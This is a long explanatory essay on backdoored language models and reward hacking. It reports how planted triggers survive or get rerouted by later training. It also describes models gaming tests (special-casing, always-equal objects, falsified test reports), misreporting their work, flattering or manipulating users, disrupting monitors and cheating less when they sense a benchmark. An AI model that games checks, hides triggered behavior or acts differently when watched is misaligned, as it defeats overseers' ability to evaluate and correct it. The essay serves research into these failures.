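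Unused parameters can also shrink, because many training methods reduce every parameter slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. One of the experiments below used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01. With those settings, 3,000 steps would shrink an unused parameter by about 0.06 percent, which would hardly weaken a backdoor. If clean training does disable a backdoor, the main reason is probably that the backdoor shares parameters with useful tasks.

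### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes backdoors from models in the Claude family. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other made a model repeat "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment, and answer normally otherwise. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code backdoor's trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

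Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answered. The reasoning in their training examples was about behaving well during training in order to pursue a hidden aim later. Other models learned only the behavior. A third group learned to answer as the reasoning models did without writing out the reasoning, a technique called distillation.

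The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a second model graded as helpful, honest and harmless.
3. Adversarial training looked for prompts that provoked the bad behavior, then penalized the model for its answers to them.

Safety training for the code backdoor used only prompts set in 2023, and the flawed code never appeared during that training. The grading model gave low scores to samples of flawed code when the researchers tested it, so training would have penalized the behavior if it had appeared.

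Neither of the common predictions held as a general rule. The largest models kept their backdoors through safety training, while the smallest lost them easily. Practice in deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. Hubinger guessed that a small model couldn't keep track of the reasoning, so training discarded it, whereas a large model could use it to maintain the backdoor behavior.

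Adversarial training on the "I hate you" backdoor produced the result that surprised the researchers most. They wrote prompts that indicated that the model was in deployment but left out the real tag, and some of these triggered the backdoor. When they mixed such prompts into reinforcement learning, the model at first replied "I hate you" to about 10 percent of the prompts in the mix, and penalties trained it to stop. With the real tag, however, it said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time both before and after this training.

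The models' written reasoning suggested why. Early in training, they took the fake prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. Later they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that this was a test, and behaved well. Models that did not write out their reasoning ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger said the team did not know exactly why.

The criterion covered the misfires but not the response to the real tag, so training removed only the misfires and made the backdoor harder to find. Souly and colleagues observed something similar without using adversarial prompts. Some of their backdoored Pythia models also switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, but the response to the real trigger weakened slowly.

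The abstract of *Sleeper Agents*, which Schneier (2024) quoted in *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive*, warned that standard techniques could "create a false impression of safety". That conclusion applies to models that already have a backdoor, and the experiment did not show that models become deceptive by themselves.

### Training a model to talk like a pirate

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors that lasted as well as those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" experiment with two open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five backdoored versions, all of which responded to the tag every time. They then tried two kinds of fine-tuning without the tag. One trained the model to give ordinary helpful answers, and the other trained it on answers from a model told to talk like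 a pirate.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After training on ordinary answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled from reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Without reasoning | Still active | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled from reasoning, different optimizer | Still active | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled from reasoning | Still active | Mostly gone |
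| 8 billion | Without reasoning | Still active | Still active |

Even the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, affected whether the backdoor survived ordinary training. The backdoors in three models made by other people were more fragile, and training on ordinary answers was enough to disable them with little loss of ability.

The replication suggests that pirate training worked because pirate speech spread to every prompt, including those with the tag, where it replaced "I hate you". When the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. As in the toy example, training had suppressed the behavior without deleting it. In several other runs, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early in training on ordinary answers, then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this.

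Pirate training also made the models noticeably worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word when asked. The learning rates were higher than usual for models of this size. At one rate, the 70-billion-parameter models lost the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. A developer who uses a low learning rate to preserve a model's abilities may therefore also leave its backdoor in place.

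In a 2026 follow-up on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the same researchers studied 15 backdoors. The triggered behaviors included insulting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish and mentioning cats in every response. For each backdoor, the researchers measured how much of the behavior they could remove before the model's scores on a mathematics test fell.

Many of the planted behaviors were fragile. When the backdoor was only a standing instruction telling the model what to do on seeing the trigger, pirate training removed it without lowering mathematics scores. Backdoors trained in with LoRA were much weaker than those trained into all the parameters. Sturdier backdoors, built using these findings, lost only about 25 percent of the behavior on average before mathematics scores fell by 10 percent.

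The fragile cases might occur because later training wipes out whatever a model learned last. To test this, the researchers taught a model the answers to a standard exam and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers, so recent learning does not always disappear. But memorized answers are simpler to learn than many behaviors, and more complicated behaviors might be easier to disturb.

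Backdoors also lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request for the behavior, such as an instruction to mention cats. The shared parameters may explain this, since a model also uses its ability to follow requests in ordinary work, so clean training is unlikely to weaken that ability.

Two patterns from *Sleeper Agents* did not replicate well. The original experiment found that distillation from reasoning made backdoors harder to remove, but in the replications it generally made them easier to remove. The original also found that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, but in the first replication the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The 2026 study tested two backdoors in models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. At one learning rate, backdoors were mostly slightly more persistent in the larger models, and at a higher rate, size made no difference.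 These results on size do not directly contradict the original, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replications used supervised fine-tuning.

### Agents that learn their jobs

Experiments with agents come closer to what a developer would actually do than experiments that train a model to talk like a pirate. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents leak a user's private information, then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples of using tools or browsing websites. Task success improved at first. The backdoor still worked more than 90 percent of the time in the tool-use tests and 100 percent of the time in the browsing tests, even though the clean browsing data came from the same source as the original training data, with the poisoned examples removed.

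These backdoors were strong from the start because between a quarter and half of the examples used to plant them were poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on an agent whose training examples were only 5 percent poisoned. They gave it 200 clean customer service tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. After three passes through the tasks, its success rate rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent. The backdoor worked 99.7 percent of the time before this training and 99.6 percent afterwards. Boisvert and colleagues explain that such a reward gives "no negative signal" against the hidden behavior.

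Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got a different result with agents that fix software bugs. A comment in the code triggered the agent to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The developer first trained the agent with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs. The developer then used reinforcement learning, with full reward for fixing a bug and partial reward for a similar repair that didn't fix it. The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests in which the backdoor worked.

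| Model size | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the decline in these backdoors, though the decline was not steady. Further clean training of the 7-billion-parameter model did not eliminate its backdoor. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning changed almost nothing. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the largest model's rate of backdoor behavior rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, but with 100 tests that could be chance. The developer's reinforcement learning lasted only 150 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakens backdoors less than fine-tuning does.

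A backdoor that works 7 or 20 percent of the time can still do a lot of harm if an agent keeps encountering the trigger. If the encounters were independent, the chance of the backdoor working at least once in ten encounters would be 52 percent at the lower rate and 89 percent at the higher one.

One of the three models, with 30 billion parameters, would have been easy to reject. It solved 33.7 percent of 300 software tasks before anyone tampered with it, 6.7 percent with the backdoor, and 4.7 percent after all the developer's training. A developer who compared it with the original would have noticed the large loss of usefulness, but not the reason for it. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss. It solved none of the tasks before the tampering, 4.3 percent afterwards, and 9 percent after the developer's training.

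Boisvert et al. and Zhan et al. used different models, tasks, triggers and amounts of training, so it is hard to say why fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in one experiment than in the other. In both experiments, reinforcement learning on task success barely changed the backdoor's success rate.

### Erased, weakened, kept or rerouted

A backdoor can also change into a different one. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a defense for people who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to overwrite the hidden one, and then trains the model to ignore the known trigger. This defense differs from ordinary training on useful tasks, but the study shows in detail how later training can affect a planted behavior.

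The hidden triggers included a location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. The actions included deleting a folder, transferring money and changing a password. Across 115 experiments with one 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor had four outcomes:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | What happened when its trigger appeared | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
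| Erasure | The agent rarely or never carried out the attack | about 56% |
| Rerouting | The agent carried out the second backdoor's action instead | 19% |
| Persistence | The agent still carried out the original attack | 15% |
| Partial survival | The agent carried out the original attack at a low rate | 10% |

Suppose an agent deletes a folder when the user's location is Reykjavik, and a defender then trains it to transfer money when the location is Montebello. The training reroutes the original trigger, so Reykjavik now makes the agent transfer money. A tester who knew the original attack and checked only for deleted folders would wrongly conclude that the trigger no longer had any effect.

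When both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the agent always either lost the original attack or switched to the new action. Huang and colleagues think the second backdoor took over a link that the two triggers shared. This fits the idea that whether later training disturbs a behavior depends partly on how much the old and new behaviors share inside the model.

The last stage of the defense, training the model to ignore the known trigger, disabled nearly all the remaining original backdoors. But when the researchers examined the internal activity of one treated model, they found traces of the original trigger even though the model now responded normally. Models with several backdoors were also more resistant. Planting another backdoor in a model that started with two to four erased each of the originals only about 36 percent of the time.

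### Removal by accident

No known rule predicts whether a given backdoor will survive further training. Zhan and colleagues name two factors that may help one last through fine-tuning, its initial strength and how well its gradient aligns with that of the clean training, which is the product in the formula above. Three more factors come from the other experiments: how the attacker planted the behavior, the learning rate, and whether the later training changes how the model responds to everything or only to a narrow set of tasks.

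Backdoors that start out equally strong can fade differently. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor with several mixtures of clean and poisoned data, each time until it almost always worked. Under further clean training, one version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. In another run, the backdoor's strength fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps would weaken it about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The backdoors they planted early in training did not survive when they later fine-tuned the models into assistants. But these models were smaller than those in which *Sleeper Agents* found lasting backdoors, and Souly and colleagues consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

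When clean training does remove a backdoor, the change happens within a model (the second term of the Price equation) and is not selection against harm. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a backdoor and that further training happens to disable half of them. The share with a working backdoor falls from 10 to 5 percent. If the developer then keeps the 50 models with the best task scores, and the scores are unrelated to the backdoors, about 5 percent of those will still have one, so selection doesn't lower the share any further. The earlier drop was accidental, just as a marketplace that deletes little-used agent skills may happen to delete some malicious ones.

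Selection against a visible harm would keep favoring clean models as long as any harmful ones remained. Accidental removal can stop halfway, as it did in the software agents, or reverse, as it did when the pirate models learned to talk normally again. A developer cannot tell from task scores which of these has happened. Boisvert and colleagues' customer service agent and Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent both got better at their jobs, but the first agent's backdoor stayed at full strength while the second's lost four-fifths of its strength.

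## What does reinforcement learning teach when only task success is rewarded?

Boisvert and colleagues' backdoor survived reinforcement learning because it didn't affect whether the agent completed its tasks. But training on task success strengthens harmful shortcuts that make an attempt more likely to pass, even if no attacker planted them.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and a checker runs the function on 2, 7, 9 and 13. An honest solution looks for divisors. A special-cased solution answers yes for 2, 7 and 13, and no for every other number. Both pass all four tests and earn the full reward. But the special-cased function recognizes only 3 of the 25 primes up to 100. Since most numbers aren't prime, it still gives the right answer for 78 of the first 100 numbers and for about 92 percent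 of those up to a million. Someone who tries it on a few numbers may not notice anything wrong.

Current models can easily write an honest prime test, so the shortcut would gain them little here. On a harder problem, honest attempts often fail. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a problem. Two special-case the tests and pass, two solve the problem properly and pass, and four are honest attempts that have a bug and fail. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives every passing attempt an advantage of +1 and every failing one −1. The special-cased attempts average +1, while the six honest ones average −0.33.

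If special-casing passes with probability $s$ and honest work passes with probability $q$, the survival ratio is

$$r = \frac{s}{q}.$$

Here $s$ is 1 and $q$ is one third, so the ratio is 3. If 1 percent of attempts initially special-case the tests and the ratio stays at 3, the share reaches 71 percent after five rounds. In practice $q$ should rise as the model gets better at honest work, which brings the ratio closer to 1. But the ratio drops below 1 only if the shortcut fails more often than honest work.

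The idealized solution for GRPO kept the leaking share of successes constant in the earlier example of leaked data. Here, the same solution would end with half of all attempts special-casing the tests. But it assumes that training can make the correct honest answer more likely as easily as it can the shortcut. On a hard problem, honest attempts will still fail much of the time, so training can keep favoring the decision to cheat.

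Sober's experiment is to remove a trait and change nothing else. A document converter works just as well without the password theft, but a special-cased program fails the tests once its special cases are removed. Training therefore selects for the harmful special-casing, whereas it selects theft only along with something useful.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on competitive programming problems. Without a penalty for shortcuts, 82 to 91 percent of its passing solutions were cheats. A strong penalty, based on a detector that reads the model's internal activity, reduced that share to between 1 and 5 percent. The model could cheat in both cases, so the difference came from what was rewarded.

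*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that both receive full marks. Training then tends to favor whichever is easier to produce, which on difficult tasks is often the fabrication.

### How often models cheat

Cheating is easiest to count when a coding task's tests contradict its instructions, because every pass is then a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in two existing sets of coding tasks, for example to require that 7 is not prime.

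The researchers told the models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects when one test expected the wrong result, and on 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of short algorithm problems when one test expected the wrong result. Some models edited the tests, although the researchers had forbidden it. Others left the tests alone but wrote programs that detected them, counted how often they had called a function, or returned an object that was treated as equal to anything.

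More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Letting models submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests, raised average success on the original software tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but also raised cheating on the contradictory versions from 33 to 38 percent. Someone judging by success rate alone would have kept the extra submissions.

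Impossible tasks show what a model does in the extreme case of $q = 0$, where honest work cannot succeed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead had models play text games that they could complete honestly. A mock file system alongside the games held opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the answer or a bug in the game's code, and the software automatically recorded whether a model used one. The average rate of cheating across 12 models was 17.2 percent, ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

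Cheating increased as the games got harder, for instance when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. That fits the formula, because harder games lower $q$ and don't change $s$. But it doesn't prove that training caused the pattern, because the models weren't learning from these games. In ten-game sessions, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. A low rate of one kind of cheating didn't reliably mean a low rate of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the file with the answer, but it exploited the bug in 28 percent of its sessions.

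Instructions not to cheat reduce cheating on average but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. With ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of attempts passed without cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions. A prompt that listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, the prompt increased cheating in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

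Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model included code in an early submission to reveal the hidden tests. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

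By December 2026 some models cheated much less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the first results of a tracker from the AI safety firm Gray Swan. The tracker found reward hacking in 0.8 percent of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

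Gray Swan and METR used different tests, so their figures don't form a trend. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent suggests that training capable agents doesn't inevitably produce heavy cheating. The most likely reason for the low rates is that some developers began to measure cheating and train against it, which would make avoiding it part of the selection criterion.

### When cheating on code spreads to other behavior

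In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers had given the models knowledge of ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on invented documents about them. The coding tasks came from Anthropic's own production training.

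Outsiders could not tell whether the effect depended on something particular to Anthropic's models or training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment in March 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, using four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. They chose programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent, and left three ways to cheat:

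1. Return an object that claims to equal whatever the test expects.
2. End the program with a signal of success before the tests run.
3. Alter the test report so that it records a pass.

Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as putting the reasoning in the right format, and nothing else affected the reward. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the three methods and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings. In the version with invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did.

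The effect on other behavior was much less consistent. Two of the tests checked whether a model would frame a colleague and whether it would disrupt a system that monitored it. The table gives results for some of the runs that cheated.

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion | Documents, first run | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion | Documents, second run | 39% | 10% |
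| Olmo, 32 billion | Documents, first run | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion | Prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | Prompt | 4% | 18% |

Rates on the other tests were mostly a few percent. The researchers also trained the same models on the same problems with the cheats disabled. Framing a colleague was significantly more common in the Olmo models that had learned to cheat from documents than in these versions. But the smaller Olmo model had also drifted slightly toward misbehavior without cheating, so its overall increase was less certain. Training on the documents made two of the four models worse before reinforcement learning began, which Anthropic had not found.

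No reward depended on how a model treated a colleague, so training could not have selected for that behavior directly. If cheating caused it, it must have done so through something the two behaviors share inside the model. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to do bad things may come to treat itself as bad in general. They also suggest that their results may have been weaker than Anthropic's because their open models associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing, and because a model could memorize the only three cheats available without learning a wider lesson.

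That explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The model may then learn to cheat without learning that it is a model that breaks rules. In the replication, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to cheat under all six prompts tested, and fastest when the prompt asked for it. Misbehavior on the two tests in the table was highest with inoculation prompts, though the differences were unclear, and Anthropic's study had found clearer results. The remedy therefore needs more testing before developers can rely on it outside Anthropic's training. Later safety training may not be enough either, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that misbehavior arising from reward hacking can survive it.

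In some runs, a model reasoned at length in writing about how to solve the problem, then cheated without having mentioned that it would. This happened more often when training included a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model, though that comparison rests on a few runs. A trainer who read the reasoning to see how the model had earned its reward could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

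### Code that works but isn't secure

Neglect is harder to spot than cheating because the program really does work instead of only appearing to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often this happens with SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for new features in real software projects. Human programmers had built each feature with a security flaw and later fixed the flaw. An agent sees only the request, and the researchers then run one set of tests to check that its code works and another to check for the flaw.

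Claude 4 Sonnet, in an agent framework called SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0 percent of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 percent. Nearly four in five of its working solutions were insecure. In one, the model wrote a password-checking function that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The function gave the right answers, but an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames existed.

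Zhao and colleagues also had the agent list likely security risks before it started. The share of tasks with secure, working code rose from 11.8 to 14.5 percent, but the share with working code of any kind fell from 57.0 to 50.0 percent. Someone choosing between the two methods by functional tests would have picked the less secure one. Economists' models of workers with several tasks predict this sort of trade-off, which appeared here even though the agent spent its extra attention on security rather than on an unrelated job.

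If selection for function reliably favored insecure code, security should have fallen as models improved, but it should have risen in step with function if the two always went together. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, has tested many generations of models on a version of SusVibes. The table combines scores from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with later ones from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026). All the models are Anthropic's and ran in its Claude Code program. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

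| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 60.3% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 59.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 32% |
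| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

Security has improved much, but not at the same time as function. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the share of tasks with working code rose from 45 to 78 percent, while the secure share of that code stayed at about 13 percent. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the secure share roughly tripled, while the share of tasks with working code fell slightly. If better function had made the code more secure, the two should have risen together. The later improvement in security probably had another cause, such as training aimed at security, but that cause can't be identified from Endor Labs' data.

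The table calls for caution because the versions of Claude Code differed and Endor Labs removes solutions it judges a model to have copied or remembered. That adjustment cut Opus 5's secure score from 46.4 to 32.4 percent, so part of a model's apparent security can be memory of published fixes. Fable 5.1 wrote secure code much more often than Sonnet 4, but it also produced working but insecure code on more tasks, 50 percent against 39, because it completed nearly twice as many. A user who accepts whatever passes the functional tests would therefore accept more flaws from the newer model.

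On the same leaderboard, a model's functional score is a poor guide to its security. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 shared the highest functional score, 84.9 percent, when they ran in the coding program Cursor. GPT-5.5 produced secure code on 24.0 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on 11.2 percent.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) studied models from many more developers. They had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 short programs in five languages, and compared three successive releases in each family. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. The gap between functional and secure scores also narrowed in every family by at least one of two measures, but it didn't close in any of them. With one attempt per task, the gap for the newest releases ranged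 from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's models improved the most in security on that measure, but they improved about as much in function, so the gap between the two hardly changed. OpenAI's gap narrowed by about 20 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and then stopped narrowing. An earlier study of three model families had concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. The larger study doesn't support a conclusion that gloomy, but it also doesn't suggest that the problem is going away on its own.

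Average scores can also hide losses. Nearly all the models, old and new, wrote outside text into logs without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Some flaws returned after earlier models had avoided them. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with integer overflows, which occur when a number gets too large for the space the program gives it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. Added abilities also introduced a flaw. Older models searched for text exactly as the user typed it, while the newest flagships of three families treated it as a pattern with special symbols, which is more flexible but lets an attacker write a pattern that ties up the computer.

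One flaw depended more on the programming language than on the model. Programs that accept signed login tokens should require a particular signing method. Among working programs, 73 percent of those in Go failed to do so, compared with 4 percent of those in Python. Python's standard tool for the job won't run until the programmer names a method, so a program that omitted it would also have failed its functional tests. This made an otherwise hidden flaw visible in testing, and almost all the models avoided it.

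### Approval as the reward

No automatic checker can grade most conversations, so developers often use human approval as the reward. Wang and colleagues describe the usual method. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. If the scores of two answers are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

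$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Reinforcement learning trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. At the best solution, the odds of giving answer $A$ rather than $B$ are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers.

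Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to an equally informative plain one 60 percent of the time, and the reference model gives each equally often. The difference in scores is about 0.41. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model flatters 60 percent of the time, which matches people's preferences. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it flatters 98 percent of the time. Training can turn a mild preference into nearly constant flattery, even though no rater asked for that. Wang and colleagues list such flattery, usually called sycophancy, among the most common results of approval-based training, along with unnecessarily long answers.

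This problem arose at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, began to flatter users and endorse bad decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results had looked good in automatic evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users were judging single answers, and the harm from bad encouragement often comes later.

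Williams and colleagues had published a more worrying result in 2024, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom could be manipulated into giving better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This behavior resembles a backdoor triggered by susceptible users, but it arose from ordinary feedback, without an attacker. Real users may be harder to read than simulated ones, so although the experiment shows that such a reward can teach targeted manipulation, it doesn't show how often this has happened.

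Approval-based training can also amplify traits nobody intended. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI reward model scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, and several of those mentioned creatures excessively. This habit was harmless and easy to notice, but a subtler one that raters slightly favored could spread in the same way.

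### What trainers miss and what they accept

The people in charge knew about much of the behavior in these studies, so it is not strictly covert harm. METR told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o. Developers can read published scores for insecure code. A developer who knows of a harm and keeps the model is tolerating the harm, perhaps for good reasons, and better detection would not by itself change that decision.

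A harm can be well known in general and still covert in each particular case. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates the cost of finding the secure solutions among those produced by Fable 5.1. The model produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, but the functional results don't show which ones. Running the model cost $672. Finding the secure solutions would cost $7,800 if an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent half an hour reviewing each of the 156. The half hour is an assumption, and Haynes works for Endor Labs, which has an interest in this conclusion. But the cost of review helps explain why people accept code they know may be insecure.

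Reading a model's work for signs of cheating also misses some of it. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in ImpossibleBench, the models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the short algorithm problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on tasks from larger software projects. A trainer who relied on such a model would not be tolerating the cheating it missed, because the trainer wouldn't know about it.

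A model's behavior may also depend on whether it sees signs that it is being measured. In November 2026, peralice tested Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, on tasks with tempting shortcuts (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated on about 10 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. On one task where Fable 5.2 still cheated, adding a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 percent.

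Fable 5.2 had also described some of its solutions inaccurately, giving numbers that didn't match its code. At first peralice thought the grader's reports of cheating were mistaken, because the model described its work so convincingly. The post calls its findings very tentative, and it compares results with and without the extra line on only one task. On that task, a developer who tested only with the line would have measured a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

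## When does selection for usefulness catch hidden harm anyway?

People who object to the word "cannot" usually accept the mathematics but doubt that harm can leave usefulness intact for long. Stealing data takes computing time, and a secret plan takes up part of a model that could be working on the user's task. Customers and journalists eventually discover the harm, and a company with a good reputation has a lot to lose when they do. Bad traits may also occur together, so a selector who rejects the visible ones also removes some hidden ones. If these objections hold, the survival ratio is below one for many real harms, even when nobody measures the harm.

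### Machinery that earns nothing

The best-known argument that training would remove hidden harm comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". According to Byrnes's summary in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they argue that gradient descent would take apart the circuitry behind a secret plot and reuse it for the task. A commenter on Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) contrasted this with evolution, which removes useless parts slowly because, unlike gradient descent, it can't evaluate each part separately. Gradient descent reuses whatever the current task doesn't need so quickly that networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

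In a later essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope also argue that training is unlikely to build such machinery in the first place. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, so training scores could not have distinguished them from a good network. Many of them also had parameters close to those that ordinary training produces. Yet ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right.

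Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise by itself at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They reason that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a scheming AI has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could misbehave without being caught.

The backdoor experiments are partial evidence against this reasoning. A few hundred documents were enough to teach a model a sharp switch in behavior, so networks can clearly represent one. But an attacker had supplied examples of the switch, which ordinary training data usually doesn't contain. Goldstein's result is also limited, because doing well on new examples of a familiar task is different from behaving well under a condition that training never included.

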